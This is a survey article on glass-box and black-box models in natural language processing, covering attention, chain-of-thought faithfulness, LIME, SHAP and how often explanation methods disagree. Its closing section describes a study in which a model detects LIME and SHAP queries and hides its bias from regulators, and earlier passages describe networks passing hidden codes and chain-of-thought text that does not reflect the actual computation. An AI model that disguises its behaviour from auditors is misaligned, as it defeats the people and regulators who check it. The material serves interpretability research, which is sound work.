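# Glass-box and black-box models in natural language processing

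## What "glass-box" and "black-box" mean in language processing

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with written and spoken human language. NLP programs translate documents, label words by grammatical class, judge whether a review is favourable and hold conversations. Some of these programs are glass boxes, meaning a person can read how they work and follow them from the input text to the answer. Others are black boxes, whose calculations nobody can follow. The large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots, which are trained to predict text, are black boxes. A smaller group of researchers builds glass-box systems for some of the same tasks, mainly for medicine, law and other fields where a mistake can seriously harm someone.

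### Models, features and accuracy

A model is a procedure that turns an input into an output, for instance a film review into the label "positive" or "negative". Software first splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and then converts them into features, which are measurable properties such as whether the word "awesome" occurs. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine how the features lead to an output. During training, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the outputs match the known answers for a set of examples as closely as possible.

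A model can fit its training examples closely and still fail on new text, so researchers hold some examples back. Suvanto's (2025) thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Enhancing glass-box methods for part-of-speech tagging and text classification*, splits 50,000 IMDB film reviews into 20,000 for training, 5,000 for choosing among versions of the model and 25,000 for the final test. Test accuracy is the share of the test reviews that the model labels correctly. It is an imperfect measure because about 2.9% of the test labels in this collection are wrong, and it doesn't show why a model is right.

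The simplest readable model is a list of rules. *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II* (Mueller, 2026), a lecture for a Boston University course, presents a classifier that correctly labels "The movie was great" positive and "I hated it" negative. A tester who saw only these answers might think the program works well. Its rules check for just six words. "Great", "good" and "love" give positive, "bad", "worst" and "hate" give negative, and a text with none of them is labeled positive. Anyone who reads the rules can predict, without running the program, that it will wrongly label "not bad at all" negative and "I fell asleep twice" positive.

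A linear classifier replaces the rules with weights. Suppose "awesome" has a weight of +10, "abysmal" −10 and "mediocre" −2. The model adds up the weights of the words in a review, plus a constant called the bias, and labels the review positive if the sum passes a threshold. With the bias and the threshold both at zero, a review containing "awesome" and "mediocre" scores 10 − 2 = 8 and is labeled positive. The sum is the entire calculation, so writing it out fully explains the decision.

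A neural network also adds up weighted numbers, but it does so many times. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum, applies a non-linear function to it and passes the result to the next layer; a deep network has many layers. The inputs are usually word embeddings, long lists of numbers learned for each word from the contexts in which it occurs. The weight of "abysmal" in a linear classifier means the same thing in every review, whereas the effect of one parameter in a deep network depends on what many others contribute for a given sentence. Suvanto attributes the opacity of these networks to this distributed, non-linear calculation and to their size, which can reach trillions of parameters.

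### Withheld, or open and still incomprehensible

People use "black box" to describe two different problems. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, applies the term to functions that are too complicated for any human to comprehend and to functions that are proprietary. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) has nearly the same definition. Somebody might well understand a proprietary model if its owner let them examine it, but access alone would not make an overly complicated model comprehensible.

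COMPAS illustrates the access problem. It is a proprietary program that US courts use widely in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. Rudin points to evidence that the secret formula is not complicated. If that is right, publishing it would be most of what is needed to make COMPAS a glass box. Secrecy can also encourage complexity, because outsiders can easily reverse-engineer a very simple model, which gives the owner of a secret model a reason to make it complicated.

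An open-weight LLM is the reverse case, a black box despite complete access. Its developer has published every parameter, and anyone with enough hardware can download the model, inspect the parameters, change them and observe the effects. Yet even the builders of LLMs can't fully explain what goes on inside them, according to *Peering Inside the Black Box*, an introduction on the research blog Blopig. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to change this by reverse-engineering trained networks into working parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a long paper with contributors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes the many problems that remain unsolved.

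Open parameters are still useful. Rudin notes that outsiders at least know which variables a complicated but published model uses and what form it takes, and can try to analyse it piece by piece. With a proprietary model, they may not even be able to submit test inputs. But when a company calls a language model "open", it is describing access to the model. Suvanto uses "black box" to refer only to whether people can understand a model, which is the sense that matters when researchers contrast such models with glass boxes.

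Whether a model is understandable also depends on the reader. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, lists technical illiteracy as a separate source of opacity, alongside deliberate secrecy and the nature and scale of machine learning itself. A table of word weights doesn't help a reader who has never seen one. *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha, 2022) similarly notes that someone with a statistics degree can partly interpret a Bayesian model that tells a layperson very little. When authors write that "a person" can follow a glass-box model, they generally mean a person with some training.

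### What counts as a glass box

Rudin holds that interpretability depends on the domain and therefore can have no all-purpose definition. Existing definitions lend this some support. They agree that short rule lists and small linear models are interpretable, but differ on which part of a system must be readable.

For Suvanto, a glass-box model is one whose mechanisms a person can inspect to get a reliable explanation of a given output. The inputs must be readable too, so Suvanto's text classifiers use n-grams, which are runs of adjacent words such as "the fox jumped", instead of word embeddings. A linear model that added up embedding values would use simple arithmetic, but a person could not interpret the values themselves.

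*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), which describes a Microsoft software package, defines "glassbox" models as those designed for interpretability, and its examples include linear models and rule lists. Read literally, this definition would exclude many classical methods, which, as Suvanto observes, are readable although nobody built them for that purpose. But the paper counts linear models as glassbox, so its definition cannot depend on the designer's intention. In all its examples, a user can see how each input contributes to the result.

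The most exact criterion comes from outside language processing. Van Ness, Block and Udell (2024), in *DNAMite*, present a model for survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event such as a patient's death. They treat a model as a glass box if a collection of simple plots describes it completely. Their main example is the generalized additive model:

f(X) = β₀ + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₚ(Xₚ)

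Here X₁ to Xₚ are the features, β₀ is a constant, and each function fⱼ depends on only one feature. One curve per feature therefore shows everything the model can do. In a linear model, every curve is a straight line. The definition also allows functions of two features at once, under certain conditions. DNAMite trains the single-feature functions first and then freezes them, so that the two-feature functions capture only what the single-feature functions miss.

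This criterion allows even neural networks inside a glass-box model, provided that none of them combines many inputs. Each function in DNAMite is a small neural network whose parameters nobody can read, but it takes in only one feature or one pair of features, so a plot can show its whole behaviour. DNAMite would be a much less clear example of a glass box under Suvanto's emphasis on transparent mechanisms.

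Plots work better for patient records than for text. The five data sets on which Nori and colleagues tested their additive model had between 13 and 30 features each, and an analyst could look at 30 curves. A text classifier may have a feature for every word and phrase in its vocabulary. Suvanto calculates that a text of T tokens contains T(T + 1)/2 n-grams if one keeps every length, which for a million tokens is more than 500 billion. Practitioners keep only short, frequent n-grams, but the list is still too long for anyone to study in full. A person can still look up the weights for the words in a single review.

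Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, applies the requirement to a model's reasoning structure rather than the whole model. People must specify this structure explicitly before the system draws any inference. In Leonelli's proposed design, the structure is a network of named variables and probabilities, with LLMs handling the language on either side of it. Fixing the structure in advance is not enough, because an LLM's parameters are also fixed before it answers a question. The variables must also be named and open to inspection. Someone refused a benefit could then challenge a variable or the link between two of them, but the LLM that extracted the facts from the application would remain opaque. Under Suvanto's definition, only the network in the middle is a glass box, so calling the whole system one seems generous.

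### Interpretability and explainability

Suvanto and Rudin both distinguish interpretability from explainability, though the words are close in meaning in ordinary English. A model is interpretable if people can understand it from its own structure. Explainability is the practice of accounting for a black-box model by other means, usually after training, with procedures such as LIME and SHAP that estimate how much each word contributed to an output. The distinction matters because of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. The sum 10 − 2 = 8 is faithful because it is the model's computation, but an explanation produced by a second procedure may not be.

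Much of the literature ignores this distinction. Choudhary and colleagues write that interpretability has no concrete definition and that some authors use the two words interchangeably. Nori and colleagues use "interpretability" for both glass-box models and methods for explaining black boxes. Mechanistic interpretability, despite its name, studies black-box networks that are already trained.

Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, use "explainable" for everything, including rules and logistic regression, a common kind of linear classifier. They divide explanations into self-explaining ones, which come out of the prediction process itself, and post-hoc ones, which need an extra step afterwards. "Self-explaining" is a much broader term than "glass-box" because it includes neural networks with attention, a mechanism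 that assigns weights to the words of the input. According to the survey, researchers still dispute how much those weights explain.

Of the 50 papers in the survey, 36 offered self-explaining methods, but only one of those explained the model as a whole; the other 35 explained single predictions. The survey focused on explanations of individual predictions, so it would have missed some work on readable models. Even so, a reader who took "self-explaining" to mean "glass-box" would badly overestimate how many transparent systems NLP researchers were building.

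*The five Is* (2021), a set of design principles for conversational systems, instead distinguishes interpretability from an inherent capability to explain, meaning the ability to give virtually any user a clear account of the system's reasoning. An interpretable model does not necessarily have this ability. For example, an engineer may be able to trace every step of a medical chatbot while the patient using it gets no explanation.

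### How the contrast arose

The terms "glass-box" and "black-box" come from software testing. In black-box testing, the tester checks a program's outputs without considering its code. In glass-box testing, also called white-box or clear-box testing, the tester uses the code to design the checks. Language researchers borrowed the terms for a workshop in Wayne, Pennsylvania, in December 1988. *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, Palmer and Finin's 1990 report on the event, describes black-box evaluation as measuring what a system does and glass-box evaluation as examining how it works.

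Palmer and Finin give the example of a repair log that reads "Replaced interlock switch with new one." A black-box evaluation checks whether the system enters the right part in the database, while a glass-box evaluation checks whether it correctly identifies what "one" refers to. The terms described ways of testing, and an evaluator could apply both to the same system. Palmer and Finin could assume that a developer who looked inside the system would find recognisable components, such as a parser and a dictionary lookup. That assumption did not hold for deep networks, and "glass box" came to describe certain models rather than a way of testing.

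Early language systems were mostly transparent, though not by design. Danilevsky and colleagues list rules, decision trees, hidden Markov models and logistic regression as traditional tools, all readable to some degree. Suvanto suggests that interpretability mattered less before deep networks appeared. That is broadly right for language processing, but Rudin dates research on comprehensible models in machine learning as a whole to at least the early 1990s.

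Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019) wrote in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* that neural networks had made language systems more accurate but typically harder to understand. They organised a workshop called BlackboxNLP in October 2018, which drew 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups. Most of the work they reviewed probed existing kinds of network, and a smaller share proposed architectures that would be easier to interpret. Rudin's paper, which appeared the month after the workshop, argued that for high-stakes decisions researchers should stop explaining black boxes and build interpretable models instead.

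Leonelli argues that this advice dates from when builders could still choose, and that in many domains no decision tree could replace an LLM. That is hard to dispute for open-ended conversation, but less obviously true for narrower tasks such as sorting film reviews, where Suvanto reports that a fully interpretable classifier performs almost as well as pretrained neural networks.

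## How to judge whether a system is a glass box

Rudin's case for interpretable models assumes that a model built to be readable gives a faithful account of itself. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against taking that on trust. "Inherently interpretable" is a claim somebody has to verify, and their cautionary example is attention, the mechanism that weights the words of an input. Researchers treated attention as readable by design until experiments cast doubt on it. Five questions make the claim testable:

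1. Can a person name the inputs?
2. Can a person recompute each step by hand?
3. Is the explanation the calculation itself, or a report about it?
4. Is the model small enough to grasp as a whole?
5. Can a person edit the model and predict the effect?

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), the source of much of the vocabulary, divides transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take it in all at once and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably leads to a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep networks.

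The five questions omit algorithmic transparency because a person can follow a finished classifier without any proof about its training. This property matters more when a system retrains itself on new data. Later papers also use the term differently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematical path from input to output is open to scrutiny. Read literally, that would include any open-weight LLM. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three properties as nested, so that a simulatable model also has the other two. That doesn't follow from the original definitions, because a person could work through a three-unit network by hand even if nobody could guarantee how its training would turn out.

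### Inputs and steps

The questions about inputs and steps test decomposability. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes/no checks. It passes if it checks whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, but fails if it checks an anonymous column or a number that engineers produced by combining many others.

A readable variable name doesn't help if the variable's value measures something else. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) set out formal conditions for a model to be interpretable to a given user. The first is that whenever the user judges that a concept has increased, the model's score for that concept must also rise. They tested three vision-language models, which process both images and text, on copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red. The models' answers differed from one another in most cases, and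 two of the models sometimes gave a different answer about which image was redder when the images swapped places. Leonelli's proposed design, in which an LLM fills in the named variables, could fail in the same way.

Weights also need careful interpretation. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also has features for old age or infancy. Someone could read the weight correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about vaccines.

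Whether a person can recompute a model's steps depends on how long the work takes as well as on the arithmetic involved. An LLM's calculation is largely multiplication and addition, which a person could in principle do on paper, but it would take several lifetimes. A decision tree twenty questions deep can have more than a million end points, but reaching any one of them takes only twenty comparisons. Lipton therefore suggests dividing simulatability into two types, one based on the work needed for a single prediction, which is small for this tree, and the other based on the total size of the model, which is large.

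### Explanation and calculation

An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it convinces people, without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. A judge who sees a risk score with a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one who sees no explanation.

Asking users doesn't settle whether a system is a glass box. "Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The paper therefore advises against scoring explanations by the correct answers or by human ratings, because people who could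 recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model.

An erasure test checks an explanation by deleting the words it ranks highest and seeing whether the prediction changes. An explanation is comprehensive to the extent that removing those words changes the model's output, and sufficient to the extent that those words alone reproduce it. These tests assume that words contribute independently, which is often false of neural networks. The assumption is exactly true of a linear classifier that uses single words. If "awesome" has a weight of +10, deleting it lowers the score by 10.

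Barbiero and colleagues turn the requirement into a formula. Their second condition is that the prediction must depend on the explanation and on nothing else, so that fixing the quantities in the explanation also fixes the output. To test this at a given input, they compare two sets of gradients, which record how the output and the explanation respond to tiny changes in the input:

violation = 1 − ‖Q_cᵀQ_f‖² / rank(∇f)

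Q_f holds perpendicular unit vectors for the directions in which the output changes, and Q_c does the same for the explanation. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the output changes. A violation of 0 means that any change that affects the output also affects the explanation.

Suppose a model has three inputs, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and its explanation includes only z₁ and z₂. If the output is z₁ + z₂, the violation is 0. If the output is z₁ + z₂ + z₃, one of three equal influences bypasses the explanation, and the violation is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

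How a model comes to satisfy the condition also matters. In a small synthetic experiment, a network penalised for violations at one chosen point learned to comply near that point but not across the rest of the input space. A second network, which could reach its prediction only through the explanatory quantity, complied everywhere. An evaluator should therefore check whether the model's structure guarantees compliance, rather than rely on a description of its training.

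### Size and edits

Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because with enough features or branches any of them can become harder to understand than a compact neural network. Barbiero and colleagues' third condition similarly limits a model to combinations of concepts that its user can reason about. A rule with a thousand conditions may be well defined and still be too long for anyone to reason about.

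Nobody has established how small a model must be to count as a glass box. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard way to measure simulatability. In its survey, people answered multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and were scored on the number of correct answers, while an earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's actual output. Most claims that a model is "small enough" are made without any such measurement.

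The most practical check is to edit the model. If someone changes the weight of "mediocre" from −2 to −5, every review that uses the word once scores exactly 3 points lower, and reviews without the word keep their scores. The editor knows these changes in advance but still has to run the test set to learn the effect on accuracy, because whether a review switches from positive to negative also depends on its other words. Changing one parameter of a deep network doesn't have such predictable effects on individual reviews.

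### Five hard cases

Three of the cases below are explanations offered for a neural network's predictions. Attention weights are numbers computed inside the network. A rationale is a few phrases that one network selects from the input, and a second network makes the prediction from those phrases alone. Chain-of-thought text consists of the intermediate steps an LLM writes with its answer.

| System | Inputs nameable? | Steps recomputable by hand? | Explanation is the calculation? | Graspable as a whole? | Edits predictable? | Verdict |
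|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier with millions of n-grams | Yes | Yes, for one text | Yes | No | Yes, for one text | Glass box for single decisions only |
| Decision tree on word embeddings | No | Yes | Yes, in unreadable terms | Only if small | Not in terms of words | Not a glass box |
| Network with attention weights | Words yes, hidden states no | No | No, one part of it | No | No | Black box with a clue to test |
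| Network with extracted rationales | Yes | No | No, it shows what the predictor read | No | No | Black box with a visible filter |
| LLM with chain-of-thought text | Yes | No | No, a report | No | No | Black box with a commentary |

The linear classifier loses simulatability but keeps decomposability, since a 200-word review activates only a few hundred of its weights. Overlapping n-grams make the weights harder to edit. The phrase "not bad" may activate the weights for "not", "bad" and "not bad", so anyone correcting one has to check the other two.

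The decision tree trained on embeddings has the opposite problem. Each step is easy to follow, but it tests something like whether the 117th number in the embedding is above 0.32, which has no obvious meaning to a person. Suvanto avoided embeddings for this reason. Barbiero and colleagues observe that using a decision tree assumes its inputs are already human concepts.

Rationales guarantee only that a word left out of the extract can't reach the second network directly. The word can still influence which phrases the first network selects. In principle, two networks trained together could even develop a code in which the first extracts a comma from every positive review and a full stop from every negative one. The rationale would then contain all of the second network's input but explain nothing about the review.

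### The dispute over attention

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested experimentally whether attention explains a network's predictions. Most of their networks used a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. Attention assigns each hidden state a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the network makes its prediction from the weighted sum. They reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

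Attention agreed only modestly with a gradient measure. Their rank correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, averaged about 0.37 for film reviews and only 0.08 to 0.13 for posts about hockey and baseball. Replacing the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately raised the average to about 0.65 on both datasets. This is probably because a BiLSTM's hidden state for one word also carries information from its neighbours, so a large weight on that position needn't mean that the word itself mattered. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) supports this explanation with its finding that attention tracks the importance of hidden states more closely than the importance of input words.

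To test the other property, Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights while holding the rest of the network fixed. One review contained the phrase "a waste of time", and the network put heavy weight on "waste" and gave the review a score of 0.01, meaning it was almost certainly negative. They found another set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same score, so a reader shown that set would have attributed the score to a different word. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by 0.006.

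Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed the search for other attention weights that give the same score. A trained network's attention weights aren't free to vary independently, because the component that produces them learned together with all the others. Changing the weights by hand, one review at a time, doesn't show that any real network would have produced the changed weights. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so it's unsurprising that many different weightings of 179 values give the same single score. They also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

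Their first experiment set all the attention weights equal. On a news data set, the F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, fell from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention contributed almost nothing there. The score fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews, and from 0.775 to 0.706 on hospital records of diabetes. It fell by only 0.008 on the hockey and baseball posts, where the correlations had been weakest. Those posts are therefore weaker evidence against attention, since it contributed little to the network's performance on them.

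Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested attention weights in a simpler network that processed each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with weights from the BiLSTM. They then trained complete rival networks to copy the BiLSTM's predictions with different attention weights. These weights differed less from the BiLSTM's than those found in the earlier search, and the simpler network did poorly with them, scoring 0.700 on film reviews. On the anemia records, however, it did as well with a rival's weights as with the BiLSTM's (0.932 against 0.931).

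These results show that attention usually picks out words that are useful for the task. Usefulness is a weaker property than faithfulness, because a word can help a second network without having driven the first one's decision. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) also objects to the design of the rivals. They had to reproduce even the original's mistakes, which may have pushed them towards similar attention.

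Most of what researchers have settled since concerns how to treat attention weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) classes attention maps as post-hoc explanations, which suggest hypotheses that only causal intervention can confirm. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses attention to explain which laws apply to a case, but tests whether deleting the most heavily weighted sentences changes the prediction. This is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg recommended. They proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models and tasks, arguing that someone will always find a counterexample to perfect faithfulness.

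It is still unclear how often attention passes such tests. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found rival attention patterns for classification but not for question answering or inference between sentences. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the question as contested and notes that the early studies mostly examined classifiers, not models that generate text.

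### Testing chain-of-thought

A language model's prediction can depend on more than its chain of thought, even though the chain looks more like an explanation than a set of weights does. Barbiero and colleagues tested this dependence in Qwen2.5, an open-weight LLM, using their violation formula. They repeatedly prompted the model for a prediction and a chain of thought, and measured how far the directions that affected the prediction lay within those that affected the chain. The scores were consistently above 0.8, on a scale from 0 (the prediction depends only on the chain) to 1 (the greatest possible violation). Steerling-8B, a language model built around labelled concepts, did far better on a related test.

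The paper concludes that the information behind the next token is largely independent of the information in the chain. It doesn't report the size of the model, the tasks or the number of prompts, so it's hard to know how far the result extends. The score measures sensitivity to tiny changes, and doesn't mean that 80% of answers would survive a rewritten chain. Some violation is expected, because an LLM can draw on the question directly as well as on its own intermediate steps. The result is good evidence that a chain of thought isn't the whole calculation, but it doesn't show how much the chain contributes.

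### An argument map beside the answer

*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat system from Delft University of Technology that replaces free-flowing chains of thought with diagrams. The system draws an argument map, a graph of claims and the relations between them, beside each answer. In one of the map's four possible forms, the quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), each argument has a confidence and either supports or attacks another, and a separate program computes the strength of the main claim.

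In the paper's example, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth peer-review request this month. Two of three LLM judges reject the first map because its supporting arguments aren't connected to the claim. In the repaired map, acceptance scores 40%. The researcher thinks this score underestimates their spare capacity and raises that argument's confidence from 0.60 to 0.90, which lifts the claim to 52%. After the researcher submits the edit with a note, the LLM draws a new map without an objection that the note answers, and the claim ends at 63%.

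The increase from 40% to 52% passes the editing check because a program applied a fixed rule that anyone could repeat. The later increase to 63% fails because the LLM decided what to keep, and its instructions would have let it reject the edit if it gave a justification.

On average, the maps reduce accuracy only slightly, but some losses are larger. Nowak and colleagues switched judging off and compared the maps with ordinary chain-of-thought on three benchmarks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with QBAF maps scored 91.4% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage, against 90.0% with chain-of-thought. On StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions need unstated intermediate steps, it scored 79.5% against 84.6%, or about 35 fewer correct answers out of 682. With three of the four kinds of map, this model lost 4 to 5 points on at least one benchmark. Claude Haiku 5.5 never lost more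 than 2 points, and gained 3 with one kind of map on a set of expert-level questions.

Neither accuracy nor the judges' ratings show whether the answer came from the map. The judges rate qualities such as validity, readability and completeness, which in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. Nowak and colleagues say that a map shows the model's stated reasoning, not its internal computation, and they plan to test faithfulness by perturbing the maps. Despite its name, Glassbox is therefore a black-box model with a readable and partly computable report attached.

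## What post-hoc explanation offers and where it fails

Unlike a system such as Glassbox, most post-hoc explanation methods don't need an LLM that can write about its own answers. LIME and SHAP, the two best known, score each word using only the model's outputs, so the same code works on a neural network, a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) or a proprietary program that accepts queries. A third family, gradient saliency, needs access to the network's parameters.

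### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It explains one prediction at a time by fitting a small linear model, called a surrogate, to the black box's behaviour on altered copies of the text. For a review of ten different words, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Delete words at random to make thousands of shortened copies, and record each copy as ten ones and zeros that show which words remain.
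2. Run the black box on every copy and note the output, for instance the probability that the copy is positive.
3. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the full review.
4. Select a small number of words, such as six or ten, and fit a linear model on those words that makes the weighted squared error as small as possible.

The weight in the third step is

weight(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

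where D is the cosine distance between the review x and the copy z, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. With σ at 0.25, a copy that keeps nine of the ten words has a weight of about 0.96, and a copy that keeps two has a weight below 0.01. The coefficients from the last step are the explanation. They refer to words even if the black box itself runs on embeddings. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took Ribeiro and colleagues less than three seconds on a laptop.

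A very small black box shows what can go wrong. Suppose it outputs 1 if a text contains "good" and doesn't contain "not", and 0 otherwise. The text "not good" has only four possible copies, counting the full text and the empty one. If all four have equal weight, the best linear surrogate is

0.25 + 0.5(good) − 0.5(not)

where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. This surrogate is wrong by 0.25 on every one of the four copies. Unequal weights only move the error around. In the black box, "good" has an effect only when "not" is absent, but a linear model has to give "good" the same effect everywhere, so the sizes of its four errors always add up to at least 1.

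Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the copies and showing the user the result.

### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of explanation, a constant plus one number per feature. To decide which numbers to use, they turned to the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP the words are the players and the model's output is the winnings:

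φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all the words, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out word i. The second bracket is the change in the output from adding word i to S. The factorials make φᵢ the average of that change over all possible orders of adding the words.

The words in "not good" can be added in two orders. If "good" comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and "not" then lowers it to 0. If "not" comes first, neither word changes the output. The average change from "good" is therefore +0.5, and the average change from "not" is −0.5.

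| Words present | Black box | Linear surrogate | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| not, good | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| not | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The Shapley values give the correct output for the full text and the empty text, but are off by 0.5 for the two one-word texts. They also fail an erasure test, because "good" has a value of +0.5 but deleting it from "not good" leaves the output at 0. The surrogate does slightly better, because a reader who thought to apply a threshold of 0.5 to its output would label all four texts correctly. Neither explanation includes the model's rule, which can be written in one line.

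Lundberg and Lee considered explanations that consist of a constant plus one number per feature. They proved that only Shapley values give an explanation of this form with three properties: the constant and the numbers add up to the model's output, a feature that is absent from the input gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Shapley values may still describe a model poorly when the effect of one word depends on others.

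SHAP also needs a value for f(S), the output when some words are missing, and most models can't accept arbitrary gaps in their input. Lundberg and Lee therefore average the output over possible values of the missing features. The usual shortcut treats features as independent, which is a strong assumption for words, since "San" makes "Francisco" much more likely. A 200-word text with no repeated words also has 2²⁰⁰ groups of words to evaluate. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP method evaluates only a sample of these groups and fits a regression like LIME's, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

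For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. If "awesome" has a weight of +10 and occurs in 5% of reviews, its SHAP value in a review that contains it is 10 × 0.95 = 9.5. Logistic regression then passes the sum through a curve to get a probability, which makes SHAP values much harder to compute, even though anyone can still read the model's weights directly. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the NP-hardness of SHAP for such models, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

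### Gradient saliency

A saliency method takes the gradient of the output with respect to each number in a word's embedding and combines these gradients into one score per word. This takes one backward pass through the network, whereas LIME needs thousands of queries. One variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input.

The small black box computes good × (1 − not). At "not good", its gradient is 0 for "good" and −1 for "not", so saliency attributes the whole result to "not", whereas SHAP gives the two words scores of equal size and opposite sign. Both calculations are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a small change to one word while the other stays in place, and the Shapley value averages the effect of adding a word over texts with and without the other word. A user who sees only the two lists of word scores may not realise that they measure different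 things.

Rudin also objects that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the pixels that supported the label "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this problem.

### Disagreement and instability

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often such conflicts arise in practice. They interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods daily. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting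 in favour of approval.

The interviewees didn't mind that the numbers differed, because 24 of them thought scores from different methods weren't comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists with three shared words score 0.6. The researchers compared six explanation methods across four data sets and several kinds of model, and found that the methods often disagreed.

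They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which one, if either, they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Both samples are small, but the participants use these tools for a living.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents one way for developers to control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about the finished network, so that their explanations are more similar. That would spare users some confusion, but it wouldn't make the explanations faithful, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

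A single method can also give very different explanations for nearly identical inputs, even when the prediction stays the same. Leonelli cites Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) for this finding, and Krishna and colleagues cite similar findings by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou. Leonelli considers this instability unavoidable when a simple function approximates a complex one, and thinks an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases is worse than none.

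Some variation in explanations is legitimate, though. The small black box outputs 0 for both an empty text and the text "not", but adding "good" would change the output only for the empty text, so a faithful explanation should differ between the two. An evaluator who finds that an explanation has changed still has to check whether the model's behaviour changed too.

### Hiding a biased model

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard et al., 2019) tests what happens when a developer wants the explanation to be wrong. In its scenario, a company intends to sell a discriminatory model but must first let regulators query it. LIME and SHAP query a model about altered records, which often look unlike real ones, so a model can learn to tell them apart.

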